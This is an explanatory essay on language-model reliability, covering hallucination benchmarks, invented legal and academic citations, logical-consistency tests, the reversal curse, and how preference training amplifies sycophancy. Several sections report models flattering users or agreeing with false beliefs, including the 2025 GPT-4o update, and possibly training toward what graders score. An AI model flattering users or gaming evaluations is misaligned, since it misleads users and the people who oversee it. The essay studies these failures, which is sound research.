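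The post also gives Claude Opus 4.7 an accuracy of about 57%, which seems to be its score on a different index. Mikhail Doroshenko lists the model's net score as 26. That score and the post's hallucination rate of 36% imply about 46 correct and 20 false answers per 100 questions, or 0.43 false answers for every correct one. GPT-5.5 therefore had about 1.5 times as many false answers per correct answer as Claude, rather than the 2.4 times given in the post.

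The table converts the published scores into answers per 100 questions. The rates in the first three rows come from the blog post. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, and its scores aren't directly comparable with those of version 1.

| Model and test version | Correct | False | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, v1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
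| Gemini 3.1 Pro, v1 | 55 | 23 | 22 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, v1 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Leaving aside partial answers, about a quarter of the answers that Fable gave were false, compared with 7% for Carbon.

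### More knowledge or more caution?

When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. If its accuracy then was close to the 56% that Artificial Analysis listed in March 2026, it answered roughly 40 questions in 100 falsely. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy but gave only about 23 false answers, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from declining to answer or giving partial answers. Gemini 4 Carbon cut false answers to about 5, again with only slightly higher accuracy, though on a different set of questions.

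Anthropic's models changed in the opposite way. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 21 more right than Claude Opus 4.7, but it also gave about four more false answers because it declined far less often. A model can therefore answer many more questions correctly than another without making fewer false statements. The comparison doesn't isolate one change in training, since Fable isn't a direct successor to Opus 4.7.

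Models' knowledge has clearly grown, since the highest accuracy on version 1 rose from 57% in April to 67% in September. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed "saturated" questions, presumably those that nearly every strong model now answered correctly. The remaining questions are deliberately hard, so a model that gives 22 false answers in 100 on this test should give far fewer when users ask about frequently stated facts, such as the names of capital cities.

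The fall to 5 false answers on such questions is still evidence against stronger sceptics such as Ackermann and Emanuilov, who predicted that models would keep inventing details about subjects that rarely appear in the training text, however they were rewarded. Carbon seems to do this rarely, at least in this test. But it avoids errors mainly by declining to answer, as we would expect if scoring rules had caused the guessing. Kalai and colleagues had already shown that some models decline more often when told that wrong answers lose points.

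Developers now have a reason to train for this, because Artificial Analysis includes the test in its general ranking of models. Accuracy has a weight of 10% in the ranking, and the share of non-hallucinations (100% minus the hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%. Carbon earns about 10.3 points from the two together and Fable about 8.4, although Fable gets more questions right. The improvement might therefore come from training for what graders check. Developers don't seem to have trained on the published questions themselves, because 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions.

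Caution can also mean fewer correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, so at most four of its answers in 100 can have been false. But it can't have got more than about 48 questions right, because a higher number would have put its net score among the top three.

### Answers with search

The news is a good test of search, because a model can't have learned this morning's events from its training text. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters took part, in 18 countries and 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025), and their journalists rated more than 3,000 answers (Security Management, *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*).

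AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The 20% figure is the closest to an error rate, since an answer with a missing or misleading attribution may still be true. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the EBU and BBC warn against comparing the two studies' results directly.

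Legal research tools made similar mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading tools with retrieval still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. Both studies are older than every model in the table above, so they don't measure how often current systems make such mistakes, but they do show that access to sources was not enough to prevent them.

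Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, explains why. A system has to look for the right evidence, choose which source to trust and use it, and a failure at any of these steps can produce the same wrong answer. The source may also be out of date. If a user asks who holds an office today and the search finds only an old page, a model that gives the new name from memory is right, but a test that counts only unsupported claims would penalise it because the page doesn't support the answer.

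When a model that uses search makes a false statement, researchers can locate the failure by giving the model a verified passage directly. If the error disappears, the search was at fault; otherwise, the model failed to use the passage or misinterpreted it. Researchers can also insert a plausible but false passage to test whether the model repeats claims from any passage it receives.

### Longer answers

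Even if a model rarely makes mistakes on short questions, many of its long answers can contain one. If each claim in a text has an independent 1% chance of being false, a report with 50 claims has a 39% chance of containing at least one falsehood. At 5% per claim, the chance is 92%. Real errors aren't independent, because a model that has confused two people will get several details wrong. Errors therefore cluster in fewer reports, but the overall error rate stays the same.

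Short-answer tests also use questions with one agreed answer, while the writer of a memo or biography chooses which claims to make. A model could make fewer errors by leaving out uncertain claims, or more by adding details that make the text seem thorough. Artificial Analysis now covers such additions in its version of the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, where judges compare each legal document with the source files and give no credit for a task if the document contains even one material hallucination.

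### Invented cases in court

Court filings record errors that people failed to catch. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, collects such cases from around the world in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

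But the quarterly figures have begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Use of AI in legal work seems to be growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If cases are falling while use grows, either models are producing fewer fabrications or lawyers are checking the output more.

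But part of the decline may not be real, because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, a third more than the database held last December. If the third-quarter figure also grew by a third, it would reach about 500, more than the current first-quarter figure. A separate British tracker was still growing quickly in the autumn. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) reports 76 confirmed or suspected cases on 3 September, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports 100 by 28 October.

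If truth is incidental, invented citations should become rare before misdescribed cases do, because software can check whether a case exists, but somebody has to read the decision to notice that it was misdescribed. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors. About 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. These shares cover only one period, so they can't show whether invented citations are becoming rare first.

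### Invented references in research

Fictitious references are becoming more common in scientific papers. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers by comparing each cited title with the record for its digital identifier. According to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), 6.3 papers in 10,000 had a suspect reference in 2023, 15.4 in 2025 and 23 in the first quarter of 2026. Two experts reviewed 400 of the suspect references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious, though AI did not necessarily invent them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), an audit of 111 million references, conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented ones.

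Yet the newest models almost never invent academic references, according to an analysis described in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. The analysis covered 50 widely cited quirks of language models and repeated the original prompts on 20 models released since mid-2024. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared. The analysis hasn't been peer-reviewed, and prompts from well-known papers may have influenced later training.

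The two findings are compatible. If a model's error rate halves while five times as many authors use it, the number of errors still rises by a factor of 2.5. Topaz also notes that many authors use older models, and papers take months to appear. The growing count in journals is therefore weak evidence about new models. The disappearance of invented references in tests is better evidence that developers can remove a well-known error, but software can check references easily, so both sides of the dispute would expect this error to disappear early.

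### Separating the causes

An error rate alone doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or fails to use it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) therefore ask each question in many equivalent ways. If some version produces the right answer, they conclude that the model had access to the fact. If every version produces a confident error, they call it a confabulation, which probably requires outside knowledge or more training to fix. They count admissions of uncertainty separately. Only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

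Lucky guesses complicate the method. A model that picks at random from ten plausible answers has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, and a 96% chance in 30. Kim and colleagues' two main models answered the typical "accessible" question correctly in only 17% and 13% of 30 phrasings. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, so researchers should compare the success rate with the rate expected from chance.

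To separate knowledge, abstention and search, researchers could put the same questions to an older and a newer model under three conditions. The numbers here are invented:

| False answers per 100 questions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Must answer, no search | 45 | 35 |
| May decline, no search | 40 | 10 |
| May decline, with search | 20 | 4 |

The first row shows that greater knowledge removed 10 errors. Declining to answer removed 5 errors from the older model and 25 from the newer one, so better abstention accounts for another 20. Search removed 20 errors from the older model but only 6 from the newer one, which had already declined to give many of the answers that search would have corrected. Researchers would also have to count correct answers, since search can turn a refusal into a correct answer. Both models would need to use the same document collection and run the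 same number of searches, so that the effect of a better search engine isn't mistaken for an improvement in the model.

The questions should range from facts that appear thousands of times in the training text to facts that appear once. Researchers can count these appearances for open models whose developers publish their training data. Kalai and colleagues' bound predicts that a calibrated base model will make the most errors on the rarest facts, so the test would show how far post-training has reduced those errors. Researchers could then ask for long biographies and sort the claims by whether any training reward had covered claims of that kind. If errors fell equally fast in both groups, that would support the view that better prediction or training makes models more truthful in general. If errors fell only in the claims covered by a reward, truth in the other claims would still be incidental.

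## Does better reasoning make a model's answers consistent?

If rewards mainly improve the answers they cover, models should be strong in mathematics, where programs can check many answers. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematical problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

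This is the best evidence that reasoning can produce consistency. If a solution takes 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the answer, a model with Astra's score would make an uncorrected mistake in only about one step in 4,000. Such a model must either rarely contradict itself within a solution or correct itself when it does.

But the score comes from separate problems, so it doesn't measure whether Astra would give the same answer to a reworded problem, reject the opposite answer in a new chat, or accept what follows from its own result. Pretraining already favours consistency within a conversation, but the contradictions in the three-author example arose between conversations.

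### Rewording and negation

For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 simple logic questions and four variations of each. For example, if the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and it is raining, is the ground wet? The variations include the contrapositive of the rule (if the ground isn't wet, it isn't raining), a double negation, and a negated question to which the right answer is "no". They ran the test in April 2026, before Astra's release.

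| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

If GPT-5.4-mini had been right 98.9% of the time on every version, with independent mistakes, it would have answered all five versions correctly for about 95% of the questions. It actually did so for 60.3%, because it did much worse on contrapositives and double negations. Changing a sentence to the passive voice caused few errors.

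More reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini considerably but made little difference to GPT-5.4's overall score. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". Without the "all" and "some" questions, its score rose from 85.7% to 97.7%. With high reasoning effort, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions in that category, and Gu and Chen counted all of these answers as wrong. Some might be defensible if the questions required inferring "some" from "all", because in modern logic "all dragons breathe fire" is true if there are no dragons, but "some dragons breathe fire" is false.

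The last column of the table also mixes consistency with accuracy. A model that answered "Cannot be determined" to all five versions of the question about rain would be consistent, but the test would count it as inconsistent. The results support the view that reasoning reduces contradictions in simple logic, though the improvement isn't uniform. Prompting the models to think step by step had almost no effect, so the benefit seems to depend on how developers built and trained the reasoning mode.

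Everyday rewordings can also change whether a model answers correctly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. The strongest were older models such as GPT-4.1. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. But for up to 23% of the questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results.

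Those figures could overstate or understate how often models contradict themselves. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases they checked asked the same thing, so a few conflicts may reflect a change in meaning. For factual questions, however, Faghih and colleagues compared grades rather than answers, so a model that gave three different wrong birthdays for the same person would count as perfectly stable.

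Models can also fail to answer questions about text they have just written. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who had spent years sketching designs for a house, then said the story mentioned only one design. The researchers found frequent errors of this kind. They assumed that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but didn't test this.

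In a related experiment, GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. West and colleagues conclude that the ability to generate good text may not depend on understanding it. The study shows that the two abilities can differ, but the models it tested are now old, so it doesn't show that they still differ in Astra.

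*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in many subjects. Newer models pass standard tests of whether they can work out what other people believe, but still fail when the stories used in the tests are changed slightly. Models also give different answers when the same facts are reordered or when a logically equivalent question has a different emphasis, and they make contradictory moral judgements when cases are reworded. The survey attributes some of these effects to human biases in the training text, and others to the one-way flow of information in transformers or the biases of human raters.

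### Facts learned in one direction

The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues found by training models on invented facts (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023). After further training on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. For other people, the training sentences put the name first, and GPT-3 could name them from their descriptions 0% of the time. It assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

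The training objective explains why this can happen. The probability of a sentence of the form "A is B" is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(\text{A is B}) = \log p(\text{A}) + \log p(\text{is B}\mid \text{A})$$

A question that starts from B depends on a different probability, that of A after "B is", which need not rise when the probability of B after "A is" rises. Suppose training raises the probability of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is" from 0.01 to 0.90. The loss on that sentence falls by 4.5 nats whether the probability of "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is" is 0.90 or one in a million.

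GPT-4 had this problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named and asked for their celebrity children, it succeeded only 33% of the time. GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt, so it could make the inference but hadn't done so during training.

Strictly speaking, this is a gap in the model's answers rather than a contradiction. If a model names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but answers "I don't know" when asked who her son is, the two answers are consistent. They would contradict each other only if the second named someone else as her only son or stated that she has no son.

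Later work showed that other ways of training reduce the curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing passages, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their results on reversal tasks. They found that ordinary training on trillions of tokens doesn't remove the problem, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one direction.

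A reasoning model might work around this gap by recalling likely celebrities and checking who their mothers are, but that would help only if it recalled the right one. A search engine could also supply the missing direction. These experiments are too old to show how often the newest models fail, but they explain why a model that learns a fact from one sentence may not be able to recall it from every direction.

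### Betting against a forecaster

Researchers can test consistency without knowing any right answers. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its negation a probability of 0.55. These can be used as the prices of two tickets, one that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells both tickets receives $1.15 and pays out exactly $1, so she gains $0.15 whatever happens. Consistent probabilities would add up to 1 and leave no such profit.

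Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a test on this idea. In their version, prices move as the trader buys and sells, so her guaranteed profit is smaller. For an event with probability a and a negation with probability b, it is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

For 0.60 and 0.55 this gives about 0.023. The researchers counted 0.01 or more as a failure, to allow for small random differences between runs. The measure is stricter about the same error when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 miss the correct total by 0.10, as do 0.89 and 0.01, but the first pair gives a profit of 0.01 and the second nearly 0.06.

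The test has ten rules, which cover negation, paraphrase, combinations of events and conditional probabilities. For example, the probability that a bill passes, multiplied by the probability that the president signs it if it passes, must equal the probability that both happen. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation rule on 58% of pairs from prediction markets and 52% of pairs from news articles. It failed the paraphrase rule about as often. It did better on the rule that an event can't be more probable than something it implies, with failure rates of 27% and 18%.

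More consistent models tended to make better forecasts, but this varied by rule. Violations of the bill example's rule had a correlation of up to 0.92 with forecasting error. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where more consistent models tended to do worse. Some of the overall relationship may exist because stronger models are better at both consistency and forecasting.

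Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair inconsistent forecasts. Their software asks the model related questions and adjusts the probabilities until the trader can no longer profit. In the opening example, it would change 0.60 and 0.55 to about 0.53 and 0.47. With GPT-4o-mini, this made forecasts more consistent under the rules the software used, but did not reliably make them more consistent under other rules or more accurate.

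Using only a few consistency checks can reward a model for saying nothing useful. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would satisfy seven of the ten rules, including negation and paraphrase. It would break the rule in the bill example, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

All the models in this study date from 2024, so its failure rates don't show how often current systems fail. But the method also works on newer models. The researchers published 3,000 checks on events whose outcomes will be known in 2028, and anyone can use them to score a new model before then.

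### Rewards for checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use to train reasoning models, scores each answer separately. If r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for the answer to question i, training tries to raise

$$J(\theta)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_\theta[r_i(\text{answer}_i)]$$

where the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the answers the model might give. No term compares the answer to one question with the answer to another. Suppose the answer key covers the question "Is 91 prime?" but not "Does 91 have a factor between 2 and 90?" Training can teach the model to answer "no" to the first without changing its answer to the second. If the key covered both, a model that learned the right answers (91 is 7 times 13) would also be consistent.

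The intermediate steps may also contain contradictions, as in Lambert's prime-number example, since only the final answer affects the reward. On hard problems, though, bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so the reward still encourages sound steps.

GPT-5.4's gains on nested negation suggest that reasoning skills may carry over to questions outside the answer key, but the reward doesn't require this. Gu and Chen don't know whether reinforcement learning also caused the model's excessive caution about "all" and "some".

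Developers could reward consistency directly by asking a model a question and its negation in separate chats, then giving it a point if the answers are consistent. On its own, this would also reward a model that was wrong both times, or one that always answered "Cannot be determined". Combining the reward with an answer key would help, but many of the questions where a consistency check would be useful have no key.

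### Training on logical consequences

Another approach uses a model's reasoning to change what it learns. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, observe that models are often better at judging whether one statement follows from another than at judging whether either is true. Their procedure, deductive closure training, has five steps:

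1. Start with a statement written by the model or taken from a trusted source.
2. Ask the model for statements that follow from it and statements that contradict it.
3. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true.
4. Find the most probable way of labelling them true or false without breaking any of these logical relations.
5. Train the model on the statements with the label "true". For fact-checking tasks, also train it to reject the others.

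Suppose the model writes that country music originated in the United Kingdom and gives this a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.3 to the consequence that country music began in Europe, and 0.8 to the rival claim that it began in the United States. Multiplying the probabilities of the labels gives a score for each combination:

| UK claim | Europe | United States | Score | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
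| true | false | true | 0.336 | no |
| false | false | true | 0.224 | yes |
| true | true | false | 0.036 | yes |

The first claim looks true when judged alone but false when judged with the other two, so the model learns to reject it. The model corrects its weaker judgement using two fairly reliable ones, without an outside source.

The procedure raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on a set of factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency step, accuracy rose to 77.5%. The model also judged 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The share of pairs in which it called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%.

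Deductive closure training also helped with the reversal curse. After ordinary training on who celebrities' parents were, the model answered 95.3% of questions correctly in the trained direction and 2.2% in reverse. After deductive closure training, it answered 87.9% and 48.3% correctly. On two other reversal tasks, the reverse score reached only 10.7% and 15.7%. Akyürek and colleagues followed each statement through only one layer of consequences, so contradictions that take several steps to appear could remain.

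### Self-training towards reflective equilibrium

The philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls described a way of revising beliefs without starting from a secure foundation. People compare a few of their beliefs at a time and adjust those that don't fit, until the whole set reaches a stable state called reflective equilibrium. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tried to reproduce this process in language models.

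The researchers first simulated 120 groups of authors who wrote about the order of 200 objects, which we can think of as tennis players ranked by height. Each author followed a consistent ranking, but rankings varied between authors. The researchers trained a new model on the texts from each group. When most authors in a group had given an opinion on a comparison, the probability the model assigned to it closely matched the share of authors who agreed with it. Some models violated transitivity in about one in five of the cases tested, for example by favouring "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "C is taller than A". Models tended to violate transitivity more often when their authors' combined opinions did.

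Each model then went through 600 rounds of self-training. In every round, the software picked 200 statements that the model rated as highly probable and had the model continue each one in five ways. It kept well-formed sentences from the highest-scoring continuations, hid the words for "taller" and "shorter", and trained the model to fill them in. The continuations tended to state logical consequences of the statements, including some that the model had rated as improbable. Training on these consequences changed the model's original judgements.

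In one group of models, violations fell from about 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the original texts produced no comparable improvement. The probabilities also changed less with each round, as would be expected if they were approaching an equilibrium.

The measure of violation is stricter than probability theory, though. It counts probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for the three height comparisons as a violation, but these are coherent because they add up to 2 and at most two of the comparisons can be true at once. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making reasonable uncertainty look more like a definite ranking. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, a second study by the same researchers, also measured probabilistic coherence and found that self-training improved it and helped models adjust related judgements when they received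 new evidence.

Both studies used a tiny artificial language that can express only comparisons, with no correct ranking for the models to discover. The studies show that a model can make its answers more consistent using text it has written itself. Betz and Richardson leave open whether this would work as well in natural language, where a model is more likely to draw bad inferences and then train on them.

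### Consistent answers can still be false

None of these methods can distinguish a coherent error from the truth. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, 0.8 to the consequence that most of the brain is idle, and 0.3 to the rival claim that people use all of it. The best consistent labelling that marks the misconception true scores 0.504, while the best one that marks it false scores 0.056, so deductive closure training would reinforce the misconception. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could also use the method deliberately to produce more coherent misinformation.

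Developers also can't check every combination of answers. Mohsin and colleagues describe consistency as a maximum satisfiability problem, in which a program looks for the set of answers that satisfies as many logical constraints as possible. Their version compares answers in pairs, but the three majority answers about the drug in the three-author example are contradictory only when all three are taken together.

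A thousand statements form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and a contradiction may appear only in a larger group. Nobody knows a method that quickly checks every set of statements for contradictions, although solvers handle many large sets in practice. If the statements can use "all" and "some" freely, no program can decide every case. Developers therefore have to choose which consequences to check, and consistency elsewhere depends on what the model has learned in general.

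### Separating consistency from accuracy

A test of whether reasoning makes a model consistent has to measure consistency separately from accuracy, because equally accurate models can contradict themselves at very different rates. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and also 90% of their negations. It contradicts itself whenever it gets exactly one question right in a pair made up of a question and its negation. This happens in 20% of pairs if it never gets both questions wrong, 18% if its mistakes are independent, and none if it always gets both wrong whenever it gets one wrong.

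Researchers could ask a model such as Astra related questions in separate chats, at several levels of reasoning effort. Some questions should resemble training questions that had answer keys, and others should have no key, such as forecasts or puzzles about invented worlds. The questions should include chains of three or more statements and logical relations that developers hadn't used in consistency training. Researchers would report refusals separately, so that a model couldn't score well by answering "Cannot be determined" to everything.

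If more reasoning reduced contradictions equally on both kinds of question, and by more than the gain in accuracy could explain, that would be strong evidence that reasoning itself makes models consistent. If the improvement were limited to questions like those with answer keys, consistency on other questions would still be incidental. A model that solved Tier 4 problems but accepted both a simple statement and its negation would show that even very strong mathematical reasoning isn't enough to make a model consistent.

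## Does training on human approval produce good judgement?

A chatbot whose answers never contradict each other can still praise a dangerous plan or insult a stranger. Developers address such behaviour more directly than contradictions, through preference training, which rewards a model for replies that people approve of. The model might learn good judgement this way if enough sensible people compare enough replies, but people sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them or for somebody else.

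### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a mother tells a chatbot that she will give her six-month-old baby honey to help him sleep. One possible reply praises the idea, and another warns her that honey can cause botulism in babies. If many raters don't know about the risk, 60% of all raters might prefer the friendlier reply.

Developers commonly turn such percentages into rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

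$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

where r is the reward for each reply. Only the difference between the rewards matters. To give 60%, the reward for praise must be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the reward for the warning.

Developers then train the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

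Here π is the new model's probabilities and π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are, and β is the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model might start producing unusual text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or give the same high-scoring reply every time.

The best solution multiplies each reply's old probability by e<sup>r/β</sup> and rescales the results to add up to one. In the honey example, this gives

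$$\text{new odds of praise} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponent is 10, and 1.5 to the power of 10 is about 58. A model that had produced each reply half the time would then produce praise 98% of the time.

| Penalty weight β | Praise after training, if 50% before | Praise after training, if 1% before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
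| 0.5 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 37% |

Rafailov and colleagues want a model to learn about a misconception that half of people believe without repeating it in half of its answers. Preference training can achieve this if 60% of raters prefer the truth. By the same calculation, training then reduces the share of answers that repeat the misconception from 50% to 2%. If 60% of raters prefer the misconception, the trained model repeats it in nearly all of its answers.

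The starting model also matters, as the last column shows. A model that praised the honey plan once in a million replies would do so only about six times in 100,000 after training with a weight of 0.1. Direct preference optimisation offers no protection by itself. Lambert derives its loss from the same best solution, so with the same comparisons and perfect training the method would also reach 98%.

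### How often rewards favour agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured how often real reward models prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

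The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common where the reward favoured agreement, and less common where it favoured correction. So the same training method can make a model more truthful on one question and more flattering on another. The 30% to 40% figure describes the reward models' scores on prompts that contain a mistake, not how often chatbots flatter their users.

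Training can also make praise more common even when its average reward is lower than the warning's. Suppose the model has ten equally likely ways of praising the honey plan. Raters prefer nine of them to the warning 60% of the time, but the tenth is so effusive that they prefer it only 1% of the time, which pulls the average reward for praise below the reward for the warning. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training nearly eliminates the effusive reply but makes the other nine so common that praise still rises from 50% to 98%. Raters' dislike of obvious flattery therefore doesn't protect users from subtler flattery.

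Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A supportive reply may feel kinder, or the rater may share the user's misconception. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when users rate replies to their own questions. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture.

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the original honey example it would be 0.41, and the model would still praise the plan half the time. Other researchers have shown that penalties for agreement can reduce flattery, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tested whether their smaller correction better preserves the other benefits of preference training. The correction also requires software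 that can detect agreement and false beliefs. A penalty for all agreement would be easier to apply, but it would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI used users' ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

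The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main reward favours the warning about honey by 0.5 points, while the reward from users' ratings favours praise by 1 point. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the warning leads by 0.2 points, and a model that was evenly split between the two responses before training with β = 0.1 ends up praising the plan 12% of the time. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, praise leads by 0.1 points, and the model praises the plan 73% of the time.

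The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company decided to release it anyway. The user trial was a poor check on a reward based on users' ratings, because users who liked flattery could influence both. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged flattery, but none of its release checks tested for it. The company promised to add such a test and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to delay a launch.

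### Replacing preferences with written principles

Developers can give raters a rule to apply instead of asking which reply they like better. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) used a language model for much of this work:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it.
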